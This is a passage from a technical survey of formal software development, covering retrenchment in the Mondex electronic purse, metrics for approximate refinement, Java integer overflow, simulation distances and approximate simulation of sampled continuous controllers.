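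Banach and colleagues handle this case without a concession. Their output relation requires equal balances except while money is in transit, when A's figure must exceed the card's by the amount in transit. The difference is harmless because the same gap exists between the models' states whether or not anyone asks for the balance, and it disappears when the payment arrives. As written, the relation fits only payments that will succeed. If the £20 is going to be lost, A's receiver never gets it, so both models show £50.

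Unlike the other three deviations, this one depends on the order of several operations. A more flexible form of refinement can therefore remove it by matching groups of steps instead of single steps. An enquiry made before the money arrives then corresponds to an abstract enquiry before the abstract transfer, and both give £50. Banach and colleagues say the simple retrenchment prompted them to look for this alternative. It also led them to a forward refinement with one abstract step for each concrete step, which people had long thought impossible for Mondex.

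### A hash function that may fail

Because the log is so small, the bank has to clear it, but the purse must not erase an entry before the bank has a copy. The purse sends its entries one at a time to a central archive and keeps its own copies. The archive then returns a clear code, and the purse erases its log if this code matches the one for the log's contents.

The proof of refinement assumes that the function from logs to clear codes is injective, meaning that two different logs never have the same code. The real card uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns its input into a code of fixed length, and different logs can share a code. Suppose a purse has recorded a lost payment of £20, but the archive holds a corrupted entry for £2 that produces the same code. The purse accepts the code and erases its log, and the bank can no longer trace the £20. The ITSEC evaluators knew the function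 was not injective and accepted it as a sensible compromise.

Banach, Jeske and colleagues, in the *Retrenching the Purse* paper on the hash, describe this failure with a model D that differs from C only in the function. The retrieve relation requires the purses and messages to be the same in both models, but the archives may differ. The within relation requires three things: both models clear the same purse, its log and archived entries taken together agree across the models, and each model receives the code that matches its purse's log. The output relation covers the normal case, in which each archive already contains the whole log, so that clearing it loses track of no money. For the purse in question, the concession amounts to:

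purses equal ∧ ¬(log ⊆ archive in both models) ∧ ¬(all value accounted)

Both purses have empty logs after a conceded step, so comparing the purses would not reveal that anything had gone wrong. The system no longer has a record of the missing money. The concession here describes the loss of one of the two properties that the certification was supposed to establish, whereas for the queue it described two models diverging.

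The concession contains neither a probability nor the length of the code. If the designers replaced the hash with a one-bit code, a wrong archive entry would pass the check about half the time, but the retrieve, within, output and concedes relations could all stay the same and the proof obligation would still hold. Woodcock and colleagues describe this retrenchment as allowing "sufficiently few" collisions, but the formulas contain no count of them. The digit reader's concession had the same weakness. Distinguishing a good hash from a bad one requires either a relation that attaches a failure probability to each step, as in the later case of stochastic building control, or an argument outside the retrenchment.

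Banach and colleagues give such an argument, assuming that the archive itself never sends a code at the wrong time. That leaves accidents and attacks. Accidents are very unlikely, because the bank normally clears purses on its own premises over a reliable connection. For attacks, they assume a code of at least 256 bits, so trying every possible code at one per millisecond would take about 4 × 10⁶⁶ years. But an attacker who knew something about the hash algorithm could do much better, so the argument depends more on the quality of the cryptography than on the number of codes.

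A false clear message destroys the evidence that money went missing but does not put money on anyone's card, so "no value created" still holds. An attacker would gain no money by sending one, but might do it to harm the card's owner or the reputation of the banks behind Mondex.

Banach and colleagues then identify a larger problem, which is that anyone able to fake a clear message might also be able to fake a payment. The card has so little room for program code that it probably protects all its messages in similar ways. The attacker would put a receiving purse in a device that imitates a payer, discard the purse's request, and send the purse a forged payment. The purse would add the money to its balance although no other purse had paid it, which violates "no value created".

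The original refinement rules this out by assuming that nobody can forge a message. Banach and colleagues note that nothing could be proved without this assumption and that it cannot be absolutely true. They conclude that the logical proof must be supported by a probabilistic risk analysis. The certification included arguments about the strength of the cryptography, separate from the formal work. Even the strict refinement from A to C therefore depends on forgery being improbable, and the formal models do not record how improbable it is.

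Carrying the hash up the tower does not supply the missing number. One option is to keep F as a copy of A and count untraceable money as ordinary lost money, which requires replacing an equality in the retrieve relation with an inequality. Banach and colleagues consider it more honest to give F a separate total for untraceable losses. A new operation in F then either does nothing or moves some of the traceable losses into that total. F does not restrict which of these happens, so it permits both a card that loses records at every clearing and one that never does.

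## Finite buffers and machine arithmetic

Two of the Mondex retrenchments looked almost the same, although one bound was in the billions and the other was five. Neither measured how far the bounded card was from the ideal one. Boiten and Derrick (2005) propose a way to measure such gaps in *Formal Program Development with Approximations*. They treat an ideal specification as the mathematical limit of a sequence of implementable specifications. For example, an unbounded buffer is the limit of buffers with room for one item, two items, three items and so on.

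The method's motivating example is a garbage collector, which reclaims memory a program can no longer reach. Nobody can build a collector that reclaims every cell the moment it becomes unreachable. Requiring it to reclaim "some" cells "periodically" is too weak, because a collector that runs once a year and reclaims nothing would pass. Exact figures make the specification less abstract, and developers may not know which figures are sensible until much later. A sequence lets them start from the ideal and postpone the figures.

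### From unbounded addition to machine arithmetic

A small development of addition uses three of the method's four kinds of step. The ideal operation, Add∞, adds an input to a stored natural number x.

The developer first *introduces a sequence*, which means replacing a specification with a sequence that converges to it. Here the sequence is Add₁, Add₂, Add₃ and so on, where Addₙ performs the addition if the result is below n and leaves all other cases open.

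Next, the developer *refines each element* of the sequence, using the same ordinary refinement throughout. Addₙ becomes ModAddₙ, which stores an integer between −n and n − 1 and wraps around when a result falls outside that range. With n = 8, adding 2 to 5 gives 7, but adding 6 to 5 gives −5, because 11 and −5 differ by 16, the size of the range. ModAddₙ agrees with Addₙ whenever the result is below n. Otherwise it may do anything, because Boiten and Derrick use a form of refinement that leaves the implementation free wherever the specification leaves a case open.

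In the last step, a *compromise*, the developer picks one member of the sequence and discards the rest. Choosing n = 2³¹ gives the arithmetic of Java's `int` type, where 2,147,483,647 + 1 is −2,147,483,648.

The remaining kind of step *replaces a sequence* with another whose limit is the same as the original limit or refines it. A developer could replace the buffers of every size with those of even size, since both sequences tend to the unbounded buffer. The developer can then split each buffer of size 2n into two buffers of size n in series, and set n to 256 as a compromise.

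Introducing or replacing a sequence preserves correctness by definition, because a sequence stands for its limit. A compromise usually does not, so the record of the development shows exactly where the developers gave up the ideal. They can reuse everything before that point for a different n. The two platforms with room for ten and twenty numbers, for which Banach and colleagues found no satisfactory common specification, could share the whole development up to the compromise. Their complaint about parameters still applies to large systems, because a system with many limits needs a sequence with many indices.

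Neilson's *From Z to C* (1990) had already defined ∞-refinement, in which a limited specification B refines an ideal specification A in the limit as all of B's resource bounds tend to infinity. Boiten and Derrick object that Neilson leaves these bounds in the specification as unknown constants, which any later refinement may restrict. The record then no longer separates ordinary refinement from the step that sacrifices correctness. Banach and colleagues describe Neilson's move from idealised to finite refinement as an exchange of two quantifiers. Such an exchange can matter for the buffer, because no single buffer is large enough for every program, even though each program has some buffer that is large enough for it.

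### Two metrics that disagree

Defining the limit of a sequence of specifications requires a metric, a measure of the distance between two specifications. It must be symmetric, it must be zero only when the specifications are equivalent, and going through a third specification must never give a shorter total distance (the triangle inequality). A sequence converges to a specification if the distance between its terms and that specification tends to zero. Boiten and Derrick offer three metrics without claiming that any of them is the right one.

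Under their program-length metric, two specifications are closer the more operations a user needs to distinguish them. A program here is a finite sequence of operations. If k is the length of the shortest program that can reveal a difference between A and C, counting the initialisation as one operation, then

d(A, C) = 2⁻ᵏ

and the distance is 0 if no program reveals a difference.

Take a buffer of size n that silently ignores any item inserted when it is full. To expose it, a user must insert n + 1 items, remove the n items that the buffer kept, and try to remove the missing one. With the initialisation this makes 2n + 3 operations, so the distance from the unbounded buffer is 2^−(2n+3). For n = 10 it is 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million, and each extra place in the buffer divides it by four. A stack, which returns the newest item first, gives itself away sooner: n + 1 insertions and one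 removal suffice, for a distance of 2^−(n+3). (Boiten and Derrick print 2^−(n+1), which does not fit their definition, but the stacks converge either way.)

If the buffer returned FULL for the eleventh item instead of silently dropping it, the user would notice after eleven insertions, and the distance from the ideal would rise from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻¹². Most users would prefer the buffer with the message, even though it is 2,048 times further from the ideal under this metric.

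Addition does not converge under this metric. If the system has an operation that outputs x, a user can initialise the system, add a number larger than n and read the result. That program has length 3 for every n, so the distance stays at 1/8, even though each Addₙ₊₁ refines Addₙ and the sequence therefore improves at every step. The distance depends on how many operations it takes to reveal a difference, not on how many inputs would reveal it. The digit reader from the bank would also be at distance 1/8, whether it misread one image in a billion or every image.

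The input/output metric counts values instead. For each operation, let Y be the set of possible inputs and T the largest set of inputs for which the concrete operation can act, in every state, whenever the abstract one can. Let Z be the set of possible outputs and U the largest set of outputs that the concrete operation never produces wrongly. The failures in one direction are then

ρ = (|Y| − |T|) / |Y| + (|Z| − |U|) / |Z|

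where an operation without inputs or outputs simply lacks the corresponding term. The distance between two operations is the larger of ρ from abstract to concrete and ρ from concrete to abstract, and the distance between two specifications is the largest distance between any of their operations.

An operation that should store any number from 0 to 99 but accepts only those below 90 fails on 10 of 100 inputs, so its distance from the ideal is 0.1. For addition, suppose the stored number x and the input each lie between 0 and 99, and n is 150. An input belongs to T only if it works in every state, including the one where x is 99. Only the 51 inputs from 0 to 50 do, so the distance is 0.49. The distance falls to zero once n reaches 199, because the largest possible sum is 198.

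The phrase "in every state" makes the result uninformative for systems with unbounded states. If x can be any natural number, there is always a state in which even a small input takes the sum past n, so the distance is 1 for every n. The buffer has the same problem, because no item can be added when it is full.

| Metric | Buffer of size n | Addition with limit n |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 2^−(2n+3), converges | 1/8, does not converge |
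| Input/output, unbounded state | 1, does not converge | 1, does not converge |
| Input/output, stored number and input at most m | not applicable | 0 once n exceeds 2m, converges |

When the inputs are unbounded, the fractions make no sense, so Boiten and Derrick count only the values that the eventual machine can represent. They call this a "fudge" and doubt that it would work well for real numbers, whose representation varies more between machines. The count also gives every value the same weight. On a machine with natural numbers up to 2³¹ − 1, an operation that mishandled every number below a million, the numbers most people use, would have a distance of only about 0.0005 from the ideal.

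Calling a buffer "close" to the ideal therefore means little without naming the metric. Fahrenberg (2022), in *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification*, concludes more generally that the distance should be an input to verification, just like the system and its specification. In one of Fahrenberg's examples, the gates at a railway crossing must close 60 seconds before the train arrives. Three designs guarantee 60 seconds, 58 seconds and one second, so under a simple distance they are 0, 2 and 59 seconds from the specification. An engineer can judge these distances because they are in seconds. A distance of 2⁻²³ under the program-length metric is harder to use because it only encodes the length of a program and is not a probability or an amount of anything.

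### The probability of revealing a difference

Boiten and Derrick's third metric replaces the shortest revealing program with a typical one. Let π(p) be the probability that users run program p. The distance is the total probability of the programs that reveal a difference:

d(A, C) = Σ π(p), over all p on which A and C differ

The triangle inequality holds because any program that distinguishes A from C must also distinguish A from B or B from C, so it counts towards at least one of those two distances. Two approximations at distances 0.001 and 0.002 therefore combine into one at distance at most 0.003, provided both use the same π.

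Suppose that users of a ten-item buffer always insert k items and then remove k items, and that k has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Only programs with k ≥ 11 reveal the limit, so the distance is their total probability, 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. If k is instead equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 100, the distance for the same buffer is 0.9.

This metric is the closest to statistical satisfaction, because a distance of at most δ means a randomly drawn program shows no difference with probability at least 1 − δ. The distance covers the whole program, so repeated steps within the program add no further loss to calculate.

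However, π describes sequences of operations but not their inputs, so a program counts in full if even one input makes it reveal a difference. For the digit reader, any program that stores a digit and reads it back would count, and the error rate of 0.1% would not affect the distance. Boiten and Derrick suggest combining π with the probability of the particular inputs and outputs that expose a difference. They call this perhaps the most promising avenue but do not work it out. With such a metric, a program that stored and read back more images would be more likely to reveal a difference, so the distance would depend on the pattern of use even if the error rate were fixed.

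Using the metric also requires knowing π. Boiten and Derrick take π as given and require only that, for any two different specifications, some program with positive probability can distinguish them. Without this condition, different specifications could be at distance zero. The even spread from 1 to 100 satisfies it for buffers with fewer than 100 places, but a buffer with 100 or more places would be at distance zero from an unbounded one. Estimating probabilities from tests is a separate problem, which arises with learned perception.

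### Refining a sequence without losing its limit

The method would be most useful if developers could refine the members of a sequence one by one and trust that the sequence still had a suitable limit. Boiten and Derrick show by a counterexample that they cannot. Let Incₙ be an operation that may increase x by 0, 1 or 2. It is the same for every n, so the sequence converges trivially. Now refine each member by removing the choice:

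- if n is even, the operation adds 2;
- if n is odd, the operation leaves x unchanged.

Each refinement is correct because the specification permits both results, but the new sequence alternates forever between two operations. For an operation that outputs x, neighbouring members are always 1/8 apart under the program-length metric, so the sequence has no limit. Boiten and Derrick give no meaning to a sequence without a limit, so these correct refinements produce a meaningless sequence.

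To prevent this, the refinement must be uniform, meaning that close specifications must have close refinements. Developers can do this by settling every open choice the same way for all n, which the even/odd example fails to do. Under the program-length metric, they must also avoid defining cases that the specification left open, even if they define them identically in every member. An open case early in a program can hide a later difference, and defining the case exposes that difference.

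This restriction is a problem for the addition example, because ModAddₙ defines the cases that Addₙ left open. Under the program-length metric, the development fails even earlier, because Add∞ is not the limit of the sequence that replaces it. If stored numbers and inputs are bounded, the development works under the input/output metric, because Addₙ and ModAddₙ both agree with ideal addition once n is large enough. Developers therefore have to choose the metric before they can tell whether the steps leading up to the compromise are correct.

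### Where to put the inexact steps

Boiten and Derrick object to retrenchment mainly because it "encourages inexact development steps throughout", whereas their own method confines inexact steps to the compromise. They also complain that the within and concedes relations describe a model's internals at some point in the development, which makes them hard to relate to behaviour users can see.

Banach and colleagues do not answer this objection explicitly. They confine retrenchment to the models before the contracted one, but their reasons for retrenching, such as a customer who refuses changes or a mismatch that is discovered late, can arise at more than one point in a development. The Tower Pattern also lets a team carry a limit up from the bottom of a finished development, as for Mondex, or down from the top, and the two routes give compatible results.

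The ten-number queue suggests another reply, that many deviations do not vanish in any limit. One is the EMPTY message, which the multiset lacks. A user can reveal this difference by initialising the queue and removing an item, so the distance is 1/4 under the program-length metric however large the queue is. Enlarging the queue would bring it closer to the multiset only if the developers first added the message to the ideal specification. Retrenchment can leave the multiset unchanged. Its concession also describes what happens when the queue is full, which no distance does.

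Still, Boiten and Derrick are right that the definition of retrenchment doesn't require developers to keep inexact steps together. Developers can choose to do so, and Beckert and Schlager demonstrate this for Java in *Refinement and Retrenchment for Programming Language Data Types*. They allow only one retrenchment, at the step from the finished specification to the program code. The developer first proves the program correct as if Java's integers were unbounded, and then accounts for their finite range.

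Beckert and Schlager compare two ways of handling overflow. One concedes it, so the result either equals the mathematical one or is its wrapped-around version. The other uses the within relation to exclude overflow, so the developer must prove that the result of each arithmetic operation in the program stays in range.

Beckert and Schlager prefer to exclude overflow because a program can satisfy its specification by luck. Suppose a method adds 2 to an even number, and the specification requires only that the result be even. Adding 2 to 2,147,483,646 gives −2,147,483,648, which is the wrong sum but still even. They call this "incidental correctness". A programmer who does not know about the overflow may later change the specification to one that the wrapped result violates.

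In a more serious example, a cash machine allows three attempts to enter a PIN. The program subtracts 1 from a counter after every wrong attempt and accepts a correct PIN only while the counter is positive. After about 2.1 billion wrong attempts, the counter wraps around to 2,147,483,647, and a thief who guesses the PIN can get in again. The formal specification requires only that the PIN be correct and the counter positive when the machine accepts, so the program can be verified if the proof allows overflow. If the proof excludes overflow, KeY, a verification tool for Java, requires a proof that the subtraction stays in range, which cannot be given. The programmer can fix the code by subtracting only while the counter is positive.

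Once the developer has proved all the range conditions, the program behaves exactly as it would with unbounded integers, and no metric is needed. The developer must repeat these proofs for every program, although KeY proves most of the conditions automatically. The approach works because the developer can prove that a program never overflows, whereas nobody has a comparable way to prove that a digit reader will never misread an image.

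### Counting errors in a matching game

The compromise and the range proofs don't help with a system that keeps running and making errors. In *Simulation Distances*, Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna (2010) measure how often such a system goes wrong. They start from a standard description of simulation as a game. One player moves the implementation from state to state, and an opponent tries to match each move with a move of the specification. The first player wins if the opponent cannot match a move.

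In their version the opponent may cheat. When the implementation outputs a symbol that the specification forbids, the opponent follows one of the specification's own transitions, pretends that it carries the forbidden symbol, and incurs a penalty. The implementation's player tries to maximise the long-run average penalty, and the opponent tries to minimise it. The correctness distance is this average when both play optimally, scaled to count errors per step. It is zero if the specification simulates the implementation.

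Suppose the specification permits any sequence of a's and b's with at most two b's in a row. The table compares three systems that violate it.

| Repeated output | How the specification matches it | Correctness distance |
|---|---|---|
| b b b | b b a | 1/3 |
| b b b a | b b a a | 1/4 |
| b b b b a | b b a b a | 1/5 |

In each row the opponent cheats once, by counting an a as the third b. Against a system that outputs b forever, it has to do this on every third step. In the last two rows, four b's in a row give a smaller distance than three, because the distance measures the frequency of errors and the longer pattern needs one correction in five steps instead of one in four.

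Cheating also lets the matching between system and specification continue after an error, whereas a conceded step in a retrenchment breaks it. After each error the specification is back in one of its own states. As a result, the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance across several development steps is at most the sum of the separate distances. The distances of components also bound the distance of their composition. If two systems at distances 1/4 and 1/5 from their specifications run in lockstep, the pair is at most 9/20 from the combined specification. If they take turns equally often, the bound is the average, 9/40. For systems with finitely many states, an algorithm can compute the distances in polynomial time.

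Černý and colleagues define two further distances by changing the game. Coverage measures how much of the permitted behaviour an implementation leaves out. Robustness measures how often an unexpected error would make a correct implementation violate its specification, so a lower value is better. For sending data over a noisy channel, they obtain a robustness of 1 without error correction, 6/7 for a code that tolerates one flipped bit in seven, and 2/3 for sending every bit three times. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2018) points out that robustness is not reflexive, so a system can have a positive distance from itself.

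In *Interface Simulation Distances*, Černý, Chmelík and colleagues (2012) extend the game to components that receive inputs as well as produce outputs. The developer sets a penalty for each confusion of one symbol with another, so some errors can count more than others. The researchers prove that connecting each of two components to the same third component does not increase the distance between them. In *Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications*, Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues (2014) prove that close specifications also stay close under composition when they include quantities such as time or energy.

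These games contain no probabilities, and the correctness distance assumes the worst behaviour the implementation allows. For a digit reader, the implementation's player could choose a misread image at every turn. A reader that misreads one image in a billion would then lead to as many penalties as a reader that misreads every image.

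## A digital controller in place of a continuous one

Counting errors suits outputs that are either right or wrong. A controller's output is a quantity, such as a temperature or a position, and a digital controller usually gets it slightly wrong at every step, so we need to know how large the error is and whether it grows.

Engineers commonly design a controller with differential equations, which describe smooth change, and then program it on a computer that reads its inputs and recalculates its outputs at fixed intervals. Banach and colleagues complain that formal developments handle this change badly. They say developers move from continuous to discrete mathematics with "a violent jolt" and almost never examine when the discrete system is an acceptable substitute. The researchers consider refinement hopeless here because each new way of sampling would force developers to redesign the abstract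 model.

### A sampled heater

Their example has one state variable and one external input. The abstract model is continuous, with state u and input i:

du/dt = A·u + B·i

The concrete model updates its state v once every sampling period T, using the input j that it reads at that moment:

v′ = (1 + T·A)·v + T·B·j

Suppose the state is the temperature of a water tank in degrees, the input is the temperature an operator has set, and time is in minutes. With A = −1 and B = 1, the tank warms at a rate equal to the gap between its temperature and the setting. With T = 0.1, the sampled model closes a tenth of the gap at each step. In the table, both models start at 20 degrees with a setting of 22.

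| Minutes | Continuous model | Sampled model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.19 | 20.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 20.36 | 20.38 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 21.26 | 21.30 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 21.73 | 21.76 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 21.99 | 21.99 | 0.00 |

The agreement depends on the sampling period T. If the computer sampled only every 2.5 minutes, the sampled temperatures would be 20, 25, 17.5, 28.75 and so on, swinging further from 22 each time, while the continuously controlled tank would still settle.

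Banach and colleagues connect the two models with a retrenchment in its primitive form, which has no output relation. When both models use the same A and B, its relations are:

G: |u − v| ≤ ε

P: |A·(u − v) + B·(i − j)| ≤ o(1)

C: |u′ − v′| ≤ o(1)

The symbol o(1) stands for any quantity that tends to zero as T does. The within relation P therefore requires the two models to be changing at nearly the same rate, and the concession C guarantees that their states are close after the step.

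This arrangement keeps the sampling period T out of the abstract model, so engineers can choose it late, or revise it, without changing the differential equation. The example also supports starting the proof obligation from concrete steps, because the continuous model can move from any moment to any later one, and most of those moves have no sampled counterpart.

The weakness is in the o(1) term, which describes the limit as T shrinks but gives no figure for any particular T. An engineer who has chosen T = 0.1 minutes cannot use C to decide whether a difference of 0.04 degrees is allowed. Banach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute error bounds, and say that an exact form of Taylor's theorem would improve the result but add some clutter. They also give a more accurate version that keeps terms in T². It needs the input's rate of change as well as its value, because an input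 that changes between two samples makes the models diverge.

The relations also do not chain, because C does not imply G. The paper allows ε to be zero, in which case the tank needs the concession at its first step, so a clause designed for exceptions covers ordinary operation.

### A tolerance that every step restores

Girard, Julius and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*, build the chaining into the definition. A relation S between concrete and abstract states is an ε-approximate simulation if every related pair meets two conditions:

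- the outputs of the two states are at most ε apart;
- for every concrete step, the abstract system has a step with the same label that leads to another pair in S.

Each initial concrete state must also have a related initial abstract state. For continuous systems the label is the duration of the step, so matching steps in the two systems take the same amount of time. With ε = 0 the definition reduces to ordinary simulation.

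Each step must end with a pair that belongs to S, not just one whose outputs are within ε of each other. For example, two cars can be side by side at different speeds, and S must exclude that pair if the cars will later drift more than ε apart. Because each step ends with a pair in S, the induction used for refinement works again, and the outputs stay within ε for a run of any length. So if every position the abstract system can reach is more than ε from danger, the concrete system is safe too.

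All the difficulty now lies in finding S. For the tank, the obvious candidate is the set of pairs with |u − v| ≤ ε. To see whether a step restores it, subtract the sampled update from the exact solution of the differential equation over one period. With a constant setting i, this gives

u′ − v′ = 0.9·(u − v) + 0.0048·(u − i)

The factor 0.9 is 1 + T·A. As long as the tank is within 2 degrees of its setting, the last term is at most 0.01 in size. If e bounds the difference before the step and e′ bounds it afterwards, then e′ ≤ 0.9·e + 0.01.

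Many systems follow the same pattern, e′ ≤ a·e + c, where a step multiplies the old error by a and adds a new error of at most c. A fixed tolerance survives the step if

a·ε + c ≤ ε

When a is below 1, the smallest tolerance that satisfies this is c/(1 − a), which is 0.1 degrees for the tank. When a is 1 or more and c is positive, no tolerance does. The error after k steps, starting from zero, is then at most c·(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹). For c = 0.01 this comes to:

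| a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | just under 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With T = 0.1, these rows correspond to A = −1, 0 and 1. In the tank (A = −1), errors shrink on their own. When a robot works out its position by adding up measured speeds (A = 0), every error stays in the total. A pole balanced on its end (A = 1) amplifies errors, because the further it leans, the faster it falls.

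These are worst cases, reached only if every new error has its full size and acts in the same direction. The tank's difference in the example never exceeded 0.04. But a guarantee has to allow for the worst case, so a tolerance checked one step at a time gives lasting assurance only where the dynamics shrink errors. Where they don't, it can still cover a short task. For a = 1.1, the bound after ten steps is 0.16, which an engineer might accept for a brief manoeuvre.

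Faster sampling reduces c. Halving the tank's sampling period cuts the new error per step to about a quarter and roughly halves the lasting tolerance, to 0.05 degrees. For the falling pole, faster sampling would also reduce the error at any given moment, but the error bound would still grow exponentially with time.

### Simulation functions

In a stable system with more than one state variable, the distance between outputs can still grow for a while. For example, suppose two identical weights on springs with friction start at the same height but move at different speeds. The distance between their heights starts at zero and increases before the weights settle. A proof therefore needs a quantity that also accounts for the speeds.

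Girard and colleagues call such a quantity a simulation function. It assigns a number V(u, v) to each pair of states, and it has two properties:

- V(u, v) is never smaller than the distance between the outputs;
- whatever input the concrete system receives, the abstract system can choose an input such that V does not increase.

All the pairs with V(u, v) ≤ ε then form an ε-approximate simulation. Control engineers prove stability in a similar way with Lyapunov functions, which resemble an energy that never increases. A simulation function is easier to find than the corresponding robust control Lyapunov function, because the abstract system's input can depend on the concrete system's input.

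Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, give a small example. The concrete system obeys dv/dt = −v + j, where the disturbance j can take any value from 0 to 1. The abstract system has no disturbance and obeys du/dt = −u. A suitable function is

V(u, v) = max(|u − v|, 1)

If the states are more than 1 apart, the pull towards each other is stronger than any push from the disturbance, so the gap shrinks. If they are closer than that, V equals 1 whatever the disturbance does. Two systems that start within 1 of each other therefore stay within 1. The rule c/(1 − a) also gives 1, since over a step of 0.1 the disturbance adds at most about 0.1 and the gap shrinks by about a tenth.

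The same paper proves that any two stable linear systems with bounded inputs and bounded starting states are close in this sense for some finite ε. This holds even for approximate bisimulation, where each system must match the other's steps. The existence of such a relation is therefore weak evidence by itself. For example, a tank set to 22 degrees and an oven set to 222 obey the same equation and are approximately bisimilar with a tolerance of 200 degrees. Retrenchment has the same problem when concessions are chosen carelessly, but a tolerance in degrees is easier to judge because an engineer can compare it with what the application needs.

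Computers can do much of the search for V. For linear systems, the search involves solving matrix inequalities, which standard optimisation software handles well. Girard and colleagues offer a toolbox for this called MATISSE. They demonstrate the approach on a robot that moves in a plane. A high-level controller switches between six velocity commands, and a lower-level controller turns each command into acceleration. The detailed model has six continuous dimensions. The simplified model has only two, because the robot in it reaches the commanded velocity instantly.

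A simulation function shows that the simplified model tracks the detailed one to within 0.4, for a robot that starts between 4 and 6 units from the origin. The researchers widened the regions in which the simplified robot may switch commands, so that it can switch wherever the detailed robot can. They then tried to compute every position each model could reach. The algorithm did not terminate on the detailed model and they had to stop it, but it found the exact set for the simplified model, a ring around the origin. The detailed robot therefore always stays within 0.4 of that ring.

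Sudden switches can enlarge an error, so the method gives each mode of operation its own tolerance. A switch must take any pair within the old mode's tolerance to a pair within the new mode's. If the system never returns to a mode, developers can compute the tolerances one after another. If the switches in a cycle of modes double the error, no positive tolerances meet this requirement, for the same reason that no ε works when a is above 1.

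Girard and Pappas (2007) prove in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* that tolerances add over successive development steps. If sampling introduces an error of up to 0.1 degrees and a later rounding step introduces up to 0.05, the final program stays within 0.15 degrees of the original design. The cases of a concession, by contrast, multiply along a chain of retrenchments.

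Girard and Pappas also prove that approximations of two components combine into an approximation of the pair when the components run side by side and synchronise on shared events. A controller and the machine it controls are more tightly connected, since each one's output is the other's input and an error can travel round the loop. Girard and Pappas leave more general ways of combining systems to later work.

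### A train whose error keeps growing

Unstable systems usually have no simulation function with finite values. Girard and Pappas identify an exception, in which the unstable parts of the two systems match exactly and only the stable parts differ. An engineer could therefore use a simplified model of a balancing robot's vibrations but would need an exact model of its tendency to fall.

*Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step* (Banach, Zhu and colleagues, 2011) uses retrenchment for a case outside this theory. A train brakes from cruising speed to a standstill in a fixed time. In the continuous design the deceleration increases smoothly from zero. The digital controller divides the braking time into N equal periods and holds the deceleration constant in each, so it increases in steps.

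Both trains stop at the same moment but in different places. If the initial speed is V and the braking time is S, the continuous train travels ⅔·V·S and the digital one stops V·S/(6N) short of that. For a train at 30 metres per second that brakes for 60 seconds, with a new calculation every second (N = 60), the distances are 1,200 and 1,195 metres. The gap between the trains grows throughout the braking, and nothing in the dynamics reduces it. A retrieve relation with a fixed tolerance would therefore fail, because a pair of trains that began at its limit would end outside it.

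The retrenchment avoids this by treating the whole stop as a single step. Its retrieve relation is always true. The within relation requires both trains to start from the same position at the same speed, and limits how far the two braking commands may differ. The output relation bounds the final differences in position and speed, and the concession is always false. The bound comes from a theorem about the largest difference at any time, so it also holds during braking.

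This retrenchment contains an explicit formula where the 2007 example had only o(1). The bound on the final difference is

e^S · d · T · S

where T is the length of one period and d is the rate at which the stepped deceleration increases. The exponential makes the formula very loose. For the train above, with time in seconds, it allows a difference of more than 10²⁶ metres, against a true gap of 5. Measuring time in minutes reduces the bound to about 160 metres, although the train has not changed. Banach and colleagues admit that their estimate is crude, and they confirm that the exact gap lies within it. Their proof obligation is satisfied either way, so the usefulness of the result depends entirely on the quality of the mathematics behind the number.

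The guarantee also covers only one stop, because the within relation requires equal starting positions and the two trains are 5 metres apart after the first stop. Applying the retrenchment to the next stop would require bringing the models back into agreement, for example by correcting the train's position at a trackside marker.

The larger development that the paper outlines uses retrenchment only where continuous control becomes digital, and refinement for the steps before and after. This comes close to the discipline Boiten and Derrick wanted, because it confines the inexact step to one known place.

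### Earthquakes and graded refinement

Some systems are accurate most of the time and inaccurate for short periods. Suppose a controller's error obeys e′ ≤ 0.9·e + c, where c is usually 0.01 but rises to 1 during a shock that lasts 20 steps. Before the shock, the error is at most 0.1. By the end of the shock, the bound has risen to 8.8, and it then takes another 49 steps to fall below 0.15.

A single tolerance for the whole run would have to be at least 8.8, which would hide how well the controller works in quiet periods. A retrenchment could set the limit in G at 0.15 and concede a larger error when the shock begins. But the proof obligation would then not cover the steps after that until the error fell below 0.15 again, and an engineer would most want to know about those steps.

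One remedy is to index the relation by its current tolerance, so that G_e holds when the two states differ by at most e. Each step then has to lead from G_e to G_e′, where e′ = 0.9·e + c. The relation loosens during the shock and tightens afterwards, and the induction holds at every step.

Banach intended the graded framework in *Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation* for behaviour of this kind. Describing degrees of conformance gives customers and engineers a more elaborate statement to read.

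The paper's case study is an active control system that protects a building during an earthquake by sensing the building's movement and driving machinery to counteract it. Banach deliberately chose a demanding case. The ground motion is hard to predict, the design combines physical movement with computation, and the ideal controller is continuous while the implementation works with sampled, rounded numbers.

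The study applies the framework to a model of such a system, so it helps show whether graded relations can describe a difficult design, but it is not evidence that a real building would survive. Grading also does not specify how to obtain the numbers. In the example above, the figure of 8.8 assumes that a shock adds at most 1 per step for 20 steps, and a stronger or longer earthquake would violate that assumption.

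Other researchers have made little visible use of this work. By 3 March 2025, almost two years after publication, the publisher's page for *Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation* recorded 196 downloads and no citations. A long theoretical paper can take more than two years to attract citations, and a publisher's count can miss some, but the figures are consistent with what Déharbe and colleagues found in 2009.

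According to *Richard Banach*, a short CV page from the University of Manchester, retrenchment resonates strongly with people who build applications. The page attributes Banach's move towards Hybrid Event-B, an extension of the B-Method that handles continuous behaviour, to growing interest in computer systems that interact with the physical world. In January 2026, the staff page *Dr. Richard Banach* still listed retrenchment among Banach's main research interests. Beckert and Schlager's work on Java is one of the few substantial uses of retrenchment from outside Banach's circle of collaborators.

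## Stochastic building control

The earthquake example assumed a largest possible shock, but many disturbances have no maximum. Engineers often describe weather, sensor noise or people's body heat with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which makes very large values very rare but never impossible. If the concrete model includes such noise and the abstract one leaves it out, no tolerance ε can hold with certainty, because the noise at any step may be large enough to exceed it.

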